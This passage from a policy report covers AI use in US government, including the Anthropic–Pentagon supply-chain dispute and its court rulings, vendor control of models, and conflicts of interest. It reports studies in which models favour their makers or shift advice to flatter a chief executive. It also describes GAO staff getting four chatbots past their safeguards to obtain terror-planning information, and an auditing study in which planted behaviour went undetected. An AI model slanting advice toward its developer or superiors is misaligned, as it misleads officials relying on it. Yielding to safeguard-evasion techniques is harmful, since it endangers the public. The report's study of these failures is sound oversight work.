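An update might make a model fairer on taxation and less fair on immigration while its total score stays at 92 percent. The agency may first learn of a harmful change from its own repeat test, because GSA's clause requires contractors to report one only after they have identified it.

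### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack a target without a person deciding.

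In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

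The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do and that suppliers shouldn't add limits of their own. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. In a speech quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, he said the department would judge models partly on whether they were free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

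On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. He said it might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that this second threat treated the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February, but he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

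The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, and agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within days. Their staff lost Claude because of a disagreement about weapons and surveillance. xAI, by contrast, had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

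Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases. He cited the company's refusal of the contract term and its public statements about the dispute.

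Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Michael later told the court something more troubling, that during negotiations in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If so, officers might have had to wait for the company's permission during an operation.

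According to Lawfare, the government also worried that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to implement the company's private view of morality. An agency using a model to write policy briefings could have the same worry.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had acted under two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

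| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech claim | The government unlawfully retaliated | The Pentagon acted over a refused contract term |
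| Designation now | Set aside | In force |

In the California case, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and designated the company under a statute whose definition it didn't meet. Her ruling also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

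Much of her reasoning concerned control of the model. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on Pentagon systems, or see what officials ask it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before it is deployed, without Anthropic's supervision. Claude Gov does have a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. The two disputed limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

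The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on a loss of trust in Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, in which he wrote of the contract talks, "I think we are very close here." Months later, the government was also talking to Anthropic about using its Mythos model. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, likewise criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against a business and attacking it on social media.

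### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) begins by describing how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of principles. One of Anthropic's founders said these principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

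The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company's conduct can meet the definition whatever its motive.

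Anthropic argued that it had no hidden way into Claude and couldn't switch the model off from a distance. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

These two points are compatible, because Anthropic's answer is about the version already running, which it can't change, and the majority's is about the next version, which Anthropic will have trained. The majority is right that a buyer who needs newer models depends on whoever trains them, and this applies as much to a political slant as to a refusal to help with a weapon. But the Pentagon could test each new version before deciding whether to install it. That protection depends on how good the tests are, and in AuditBench an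 AI investigator usually failed to find planted behaviour in the hardest models.

The reasoning also applies to every other developer that trains its own models. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits Grok and ChatGPT, but Anthropic differed from their developers in refusing the contract term.

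The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. The majority also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company later received the Pentagon's evidence and lost a request for reconsideration. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion.

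The courts don't conflict on what counts as a supply chain risk, because they applied different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Their disagreement about motive is harder to explain, since both examined the same dispute. It may come partly from the different actions they reviewed: Lin had to account for a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

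### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She argued that "manipulate," which the law lists with words such as "sabotage," should have a similar meaning and cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law doesn't apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

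Her reading gives a buyer less protection against a well-meaning vendor that obstructs its work. However, an agency can respond to an open restriction by buying something else, which it can't do if the restriction is secret.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although what members of Congress said about the law points to different threats.

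The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems.

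### Overruling a government, or punishing a vendor

The appeals court majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). People who approve of Anthropic's two limits should still take this seriously, because other vendors could use the same kind of contract term to forbid any help with deportations or with running abortion clinics. If a legislature has told an agency to do either, the agency can't let a supplier decide otherwise.

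The opposite danger is that officials use security powers to punish a company for limits it stated openly. Hegseth and the heads of other agencies can all use the 2018 law. They must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security, which would be hard to justify over a model's answers about school meals. But under the majority's reading they don't need to show bad intent, and judges tend to defer to officials on security. A vendor that expects this treatment has a reason to accept whatever terms officials propose.

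A vendor also has a reason to move its limits from the contract into the product, where an agency will find them harder to see. OpenAI took over Anthropic's lost Pentagon business. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would restrict the same two uses through its own usage constraints instead of contractual protections, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo. If such constraints work, they give a vendor more practical control than a contract does, because a customer can break a promise more easily than it can make a model answer. They would also seem to fit the majority's definition of manipulation at least as well as Anthropic's contract terms did.

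An agency can avoid much of this conflict by listing its intended uses in the solicitation and requiring each bidder to list its limits on use, including those it has trained into the model. If a bidder's limits rule out an intended use, the agency can choose another bidder. The Pentagon also had contractors building Claude into systems they supplied, but it could have banned Claude from those systems by contract without restricting the contractors' other work. The government's lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Hegseth had originally announced that they would not be free to do so.

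NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs national security agencies to limit what commercial entities can do through "contractual clauses or other means", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### Ways to keep control of a model

An agency can also reduce a vendor's power by choosing where the model runs and when it changes. It can combine the five options below.

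| Arrangement | Who can change the model | What the agency can inspect | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service | The vendor, within the contract's terms | Answers, plus any documents the vendor supplies | Control over when the model changes |
| Government cloud | The developer trains new versions, but the government can decide when to install them | Answers, its own usage logs and tests of each version | Quick access to new versions |
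| Version pinning | Nobody, until the agency accepts a new version or the vendor retires the old one | Whatever the hosting arrangement allows, with more time to test | New abilities and fixes |
| Self-hosted open weights | The agency, or the contractor that runs the model for it | Answers and internals, but usually not training data | The most capable models and some vendor support |
| Several suppliers | Each vendor, for its own model | Differences between the models' answers | Staff time, and consistency between offices |

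Version pinning keeps an agency on one fixed version until it accepts a new one. It is the cheapest way to keep a test result valid, but the contract has to specify what stays fixed. A vendor could leave the model alone and still change the filters or the system prompt, so an agency should pin those too. It should also ask for a period in which both the old and new versions are available, because 30 days' notice of a retirement isn't enough if its political test takes six weeks.

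Pinning also has a drawback that grows with time. The model's knowledge goes out of date, and any known weakness remains until the agency switches to a newer version. The D.C. Circuit's remark about amber is a fair objection to pinning one version for years, but a weaker one to pinning it for a few months while the agency tests the next.

Claude Gov ran in a government-controlled installation. Anthropic had no access to the model after supplying it, so it couldn't have changed the answers unnoticed mid-contract. This did not protect against a decision by the government itself, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. An agency also needs the legal right to keep using its copy. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring rights in AI systems in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute exposed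 a conflicted strategy.

Open weights are model files that anyone can download. An agency that runs a model with open weights on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer closes, changes its mind or receives an order like the one of 12 June. Its auditors can also examine the model's internals. But the model keeps any slant from its original training, and several of the most capable downloadable models come from Chinese developers whose products some governments restrict.

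Self-hosting also shifts the power to tune the model from the vendor to the agency. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with as few as 50 examples, and a political appointee could have staff do the same to a downloaded model. An agency can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file. An outside auditor should hold the fingerprint, along with copies of the system prompt and filters.

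Using several suppliers protects an agency best against suspension and withdrawal. It also lets officials put a sensitive question to two models and check whether one leaves out evidence the other includes. Multiple suppliers help less against a slant the models share, and most commercial models lean the same way on American political questions. They also multiply the testing, since three vendors that each release four versions a year would require 12 rounds of tests annually. At 400 pairs a round, that is 4,800 pairs and 9,600 answers to grade. A small office could instead pin one model for daily work and keep a second one tested and under contract as a backup.

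## Which conflicts of interest arise, and which do the rules reach?

A vendor or official who can shape a model's answers may also gain from them. An official may own part of the vendor, or a vendor's model may advise on a matter that affects the vendor. Evaluators may take payment from the companies they evaluate, and governments may want answers that favour them. US law is strictest about officials' own financial interests and has very few rules about governments wanting favourable answers.

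### Officials with a stake in a vendor

Elon Musk owned xAI while he led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, in the first months of 2025. He was a special government employee, a temporary appointee who normally works no more than 130 days a year. Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025) cited three people who said his team was expanding its use of Grok to analyse government data. Reuters also reported that DOGE staff had told Homeland Security officials to use Grok before the department had approved it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed employees towards any particular product, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A congressional letter released by the Office of Rep. Beyer raised the similar case of a DOGE staffer who also worked at SpaceX and had reportedly built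 colleagues an assistant that ran on Grok-2.

The main law is section 208 of the federal criminal code. The Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994) summarises it as a ban on employees taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that affects their own finances, or those of certain people with ties to them. The US Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* expressly includes special government employees, so it covered Musk. Choosing Grok for an agency would probably count as a particular matter, but urging every agency to use more AI might be too general.

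Whether Musk himself took part is harder to establish. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Reuters that direct involvement by Musk in decisions to use Grok could break the law, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Richard Painter Quoted by Reuters About Musk’s Possible Conflict of Interest* (2025). The reports describe what his staff did, which isn't enough on its own to show that he was involved. The White House had said that Musk would excuse himself from any matter in which he had a conflict.

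The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025) lists dozens of other actions as questionable. It reports that Musk's companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from enforcement cases, many of which then stalled or ended. Warren is a Democrat and a critic of Musk, but the report says that not every listed action broke the law.

Section 208 applies only while someone works for the government. Musk had left before xAI met GSA on 4 June 2025, and FedScoop reported that he didn't attend the meeting. In autumn 2026 he returned in another role. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reports that he and Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, had joined a Pentagon study of automated and AI-powered weapons whose recommendations could benefit their companies. Section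 208 would cover them if the Pentagon appointed them as government employees, but perhaps not if they serve as outside advisers. A broad study of future warfare may also be too general to count as a particular matter.

SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, so any official who buys its stock now has a stake in Grok. Michael Obadal, the Army's undersecretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 worth on the first day, according to Levinthal (2026), in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*. An Army spokesman said Obadal used an ordinary online brokerage, as any member of the public could. The legal question, however, is what he does as an official while he holds the shares. SpaceX has no Army contracts, and ethics regulations have long exempted small holdings of listed stock. But soldiers can use Grok on GenAI.mil, so an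 Army official could face a decision that affects the company.

Campaign donations can also give officials a reason to favour a vendor. Section 208 doesn't normally cover them, because campaign money isn't the official's own. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025, and Brockman helped fund another group that backs candidates of both parties who want lighter AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates of both parties who want stronger AI rules. Federal contractors may not contribute to federal candidates or parties, but their owners and executives may give their own money. These donations aren't evidence that any model is slanted, but they give an agency reason to check its vendor's model for slant on AI regulation.

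### Licences for a dollar or less

FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their models for $1 per agency per year, and that Microsoft, Google and Meta made similar offers for less than a dollar. xAI's 42-cent offer lasted 18 months, longer than any earlier deal in the same GSA programme. It included xAI engineers to help agencies build Grok into their work, and an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

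A vendor that charges almost nothing presumably expects to gain in some other way, most obviously from later sales. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI offers with Microsoft's response to cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade. ProPublica, where Dudley works, had earlier reported that agencies found it hard to leave once the free period ended and they had to pay. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent request from the administration to improve security.

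Branch, of Public Citizen, similarly argues that the $1 contracts could lock agencies into a few large companies' products and sideline smaller competitors. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum defended the xAI deal by saying that wide access to advanced models is essential to efficient and accountable government. Low prices let an agency try several vendors, which makes it less dependent on any one, but this benefit shrinks if staff spend 18 months building prompts, files and habits around a single model. An agency could ask for the full renewal price before accepting a low-price offer, and budget for a switch.

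### What the purchasing rules cover

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* covers contractors' conflicts of interest. It requires contracting officers to look for organisational conflicts early, and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate significant ones before awarding a contract. An agency head can waive the rules in writing. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposed replacement, defines three types of organisational conflict.

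Suppose the Commerce Department is drafting a rule requiring AI developers to give outside auditors access to their models. Its officials use one developer's chatbot to summarise the public comments and to help plan the purchase of an auditing system.

| Conflict | Definition | How it could arise here |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A contractor has information from the government that rival bidders lack | The developer learns from officials' prompts what the department plans to buy |
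| Biased ground rules | A contractor has influenced the requirements or selection criteria for another contract | The chatbot drafts requirements that suit its developer's own product |
| Impaired objectivity | A contractor has an interest that could make its advice less than impartial | The chatbot plays down comments in favour of a rule that would cost its developer money |

Impaired objectivity is the type of conflict that comes closest to the problem of slanted advice. George Washington University defines it as occurring when a contractor's other interests "create an economic incentive to provide biased advice". The agency doesn't have to prove that the advice was biased, which would help a buyer who can't see inside a model. A guide from the law firm Sheppard Mullin lists work on agency policies and regulations as one type of impaired objectivity. In *Alion Science & Technology Corp.*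 (2006), for example, GAO upheld a challenge to a Pentagon contract for advice on the radio spectrum. The winning company also made equipment that its advice could affect.

If a consulting firm owned by an AI developer wrote the Commerce Department's summary, a contracting officer would have to deal with the conflict. The rules fit a chatbot licence badly. The contracting officer looks for conflicts in the planned purchase, but a general-purpose licence doesn't mention the audit rule, and the conflict appears months later when somebody types a question. The contractor may also be a reseller or integrator with no stake in the rule, and the developer that supplies the model might fall outside the proposed definitions, which cover a contractor and its affiliates.

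The usual remedies don't fit well either. A firewall between two teams of consultants can keep one team's interests out of the other's work, but it can't remove the influence training has already had on a model's answers. The department could switch to a rival developer's model, but the audit rule would bind the rival too. It might do better to use a model from an organisation outside the rule's scope, or to have staff read the comments themselves.

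A strict reading of the rule on biased ground rules, by contrast, would cover too much. Subpart 9.5 generally bars a contractor that helps prepare a work statement from supplying what the agency then buys. If a chatbot's help with a draft counted, an official who used ChatGPT to tidy the wording could disqualify OpenAI, and a department that used three companies' chatbots might disqualify all three. Unequal access to information is easier to prevent, since an agency can run the model where the developer can't see the prompts. But the definition of this conflict concerns competition for contracts, so it wouldn't cover a developer that used early knowledge of the audit rule to lobby against it.

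Congress ordered an update of these rules in December 2022, with a deadline of June 2024. Agencies proposed one in January 2025, but it would exempt purchases of commercial products and purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold, a few hundred thousand dollars. Judged by its price, a one-dollar licence would fall below that threshold even if 10,000 officials used it. According to a December 2025 memo from the Department of Commerce (2025), a wider overhaul of purchasing rules left the new conflict provisions to later policy. In July 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026) complained that the update still wasn't final and asked for a timetable.

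### Do models favour their makers?

The test in the purchasing rules is whether a contractor has a reason to give biased advice. Researchers have tested whether models actually favour their developers and found that some do, usually by small amounts.

Finke and Casper (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Corporate Loyalty*, and registered their method beforehand. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models graded how favourable each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5.

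The analysis had to allow for some models giving more favorable answers about every company, and for some companies' scandals being worse. Suppose Grok's answers average 3.5 points on stories about xAI and 3.0 on stories about other companies, while answers from other developers' models average 2.8 on the xAI stories and 2.9 on the rest. Grok's answers are 0.5 points more favorable to xAI than to other companies, and the other models' answers are 0.1 points less favorable to it, so Grok's partiality is 0.6 points. Dividing by the 4 points between the lowest and highest grades gives 0.15.

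Those averages are invented, but the result is close to the 0.148 that Finke and Casper found for xAI. DeepSeek scored 0.082, Anthropic 0.047 and OpenAI 0.036. Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect. OpenAI's score equals about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale, which is too small for an official to notice in a single answer.

Finke and Casper gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article on OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, and added that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." They chose this as an extreme example. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model showed the least. That may be real progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising a test.

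*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bias in practical advice. Users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and said they were considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

Another experiment is closer to a policy briefing. A user with an interesting job had an offer of better-paid but duller work, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the paper as more favourable to moving when Anthropic had made the offer. The selection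 of papers could be biased even if each citation was accurate. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but in only 6 percent when Anthropic was the current employer.

Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results may make Claude look worse than its rivals. But Finke and Casper, using a separate test, also found that Claude favoured Anthropic. Both teams found that Google's models don't favour Google. Their results differ on OpenAI, where any effect is small.

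A model may also favour its maker when it compares products. Betley's team asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but they were randomly labelled as the work of different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and the one labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26 percent. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on the proofs. An agency that used a model to score bids from AI companies could end up with the same bias in its scores. Subpart 9.5 bars contractors from evaluating their own offers without safeguards, but it was written for contractors' staff.

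Removing the names reduces bias more than asking for fairness. Codex stayed biased when told to load only the data suitable for a fair assessment, but became unbiased when told to load only the questions and answers. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, likewise found that an instruction to be neutral barely helped. They tested older models on decisions such as whether a hospital chatbot was safe. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a chatbot powered by GPT at 4.77 out of 7 for safety and one powered by Gemini at 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12 respectively. The preference depended on the name in the system prompt, and an agency may be able to leave that name out.

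There is still little evidence on the case that matters most here, because none of these experiments asked a model to analyse a real draft regulation that would bind its developer, or used an agency's own product. A tester can't swap company names if the rule covers every AI developer, but could write a matching rule for another industry, such as audits of drug companies, and compare how the model presents the costs and benefits of each.

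### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Before using a commercial cloud service, agencies rely partly on outside assessors to check the provider's security claims. Dudley reports that ProPublica found the providers pay these assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to please their clients. DOGE's early cuts targeted the small federal office meant to ensure that such services are secure, so the government may be less able to catch a lenient assessment.

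Cloud providers pay their own assessors, as companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. This spares taxpayers the cost, but it depends on someone being able to penalise a careless assessor. The purchasing rules offer little help, because Subpart 9.5 covers contractors that the government hires, and a cloud assessor works for the provider.

No comparable system exists for assessing political slant, and developers often grade their own models. If the government created such a system, it could collect a fee from each vendor and choose the assessor itself. The vendor would still pay for the assessment but couldn't reward a favourable result with more work.

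### Governments that want favourable answers

A government can change automated text to suit itself. During the shutdown of October 2025, the US Education Department rewrote the automatic email replies of staff on unpaid leave to blame Democratic senators. The department said it was telling people why nobody could respond. A federal judge ruled that the department had violated the employees' right to free speech. No AI was involved, but an agency could change a chatbot's system prompt in a similar way just as easily, and a chatbot has no free speech rights to assert.

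A model may also adjust its advice to suit its superiors without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. The facts about each investment stayed the same, but two sentences in the system prompt varied, telling the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The results suggest that models shifted their advice to serve the chief executive's personal incentives. This is indirect evidence about governments, since a minister's incentives differ from an executive's and the study involved no political questions.

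US conflict rules barely address this problem. Section 208 concerns officials' finances and exempts the president, and Subpart 9.5 concerns contractors. Congress forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". That ban might cover a public chatbot that praised the administration, but probably not an internal briefing that flattered a cabinet secretary. An inspector general could look for such flattery by adapting the *Loyalty Capture* design, giving an agency's assistant the same policy question several times and changing only whether it reports to the secretary, Congress or an auditor.

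## Would present oversight catch political tuning?

Present oversight would probably catch political tuning that is obvious to users, as happened with Grok in 2025. It would probably miss a slant limited to a few topics, because the bodies that oversee agencies mostly examine policies, risk assessments and security, and rarely test what a model writes. No national auditor or inspector general appears to have published a test for political slant in a model that officials use.

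### What auditors have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national auditor, was examining government algorithms before most government offices had heard of chatbots. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it reported that its staff could analyse the algorithms they audited, which were not black boxes. It also warned that the government could become dependent on outside suppliers. In one case, it found that the responsible minister had no information about an algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier.

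The court then wrote basic requirements, because the government had none, and applied them to nine algorithms. Three algorithms met all of them, according to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police didn't check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs and couldn't verify for itself that the results were correct. An office in that position would find it much harder to verify a language model's policy summary, which has no single correct version.

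In 2024 the court surveyed 70 organisations. Together they had used 433 AI systems, 167 of them experimentally, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. NL Times (2024) reported that at least 120 were in regular use, and that the organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of those.

British scrutiny has also concentrated on how much departments use AI and how much they disclose. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 percent had deployed AI (*Use of artificial intelligence in government*, 2024). In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the government's algorithm register held only 33 records that January.

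In the United States, GAO has mostly counted AI uses and examined purchases. It found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Its 2026 purchasing study found that agencies don't systematically collect lessons from their AI contracts, which makes it harder to reuse good terms and improve tests, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. If one agency devised a good test for political slant, others might never hear of it.

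Inspectors general, who investigate from inside each department, have found that some departments skipped basic steps. According to USDA OIG (2026), the Agriculture Department put adopting AI ahead of the required controls and hadn't adequately assessed the risks of all its uses. Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026) reported that the department had no policy on generative AI.

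The Department of Veterans Affairs gives staff two chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. VA OIG (2026) found that the department hadn't applied the minimum risk practices to either tool, and that its leaders compared the tools to search engines. FedScoop reported that the inspector general called the comparison flawed because generative AI synthesises information. The comparison would also hide political slant, because a search engine lists sources for the reader to choose from, while a chat tool makes that choice itself and may not mention what it left out.

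The health department's inspector general was also reviewing AI governance by July 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026).

### An auditor that tested the models themselves

GAO has shown that an auditor can test commercial models without anyone's permission. In spring 2026, its staff tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan a terrorist attack. All four refused or resisted at some point, but the staff used common techniques to get around the safeguards. GAO reported in November that each model had supplied usable information.

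GAO tested the models without their developers' knowledge, and outside experts checked the results, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO sent one company's model more than 300 prompts. It withheld the prompts from its report for safety reasons, and didn't reveal which result came from which model.

Secrecy would help a political test too, since a vendor can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about. But GAO would need hundreds of paired prompts to test for slant, because one lopsided answer proves very little, while one harmful answer is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. GAO also gave each model only one test, split across two scenarios, which isn't enough to rank the models. Anthropic disputed the comparison between them.

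Timing would be a bigger problem when testing for political slant. GAO released its findings at least five months after the tests, and all four companies said their products had improved in the meantime. A report on slant published that late might describe a model that agencies no longer used. GAO also tested widely used commercial platforms, not an agency's own assistant.

Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study, and other members of Congress could ask GAO for a slant test in the same way.

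### Legislators, courts and reporters

In October 2026 two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a briefing on President Trump's use of chatbots. They cited reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Their questions covered vendor contracts, record-keeping and past incidents, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). As members of the minority, they couldn't compel an answer, but their party will be able to issue subpoenas through House committees when it takes control of the chamber in January 2027.

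A subpoena is useful only if the records exist. The National Archives says agencies should keep AI prompts and results when they rely on them in decisions, but each agency decides whether it has relied on them.

Courts can order companies and officials to produce evidence, but only if somebody brings a case. The two rulings on Anthropic concerned the company's limits on use and the government's reasons for excluding it. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that the California judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless". Neither case required a court to decide whether Claude's answers were politically slanted. A citizen harmed by a slanted briefing would have to find out that a model had contributed to it before bringing a case about the model's slant.

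Newspapers have tested models' politics more thoroughly than any auditor has, but they test the models the public can use. Outside groups can sometimes learn what happens inside agencies by requesting records. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration, obtained housing department emails about AI and deregulation. It also describes a February 2025 GSA guide that encouraged agencies to use AI to find rules to remove and to carry out "AI-assisted policy impact analysis and recommendation". A slanted model could do a lot of damage in such work, and a line in the yearly AI inventory wouldn't show how the agency had worded its instructions to the model.

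### Has anyone enforced M-26-04?

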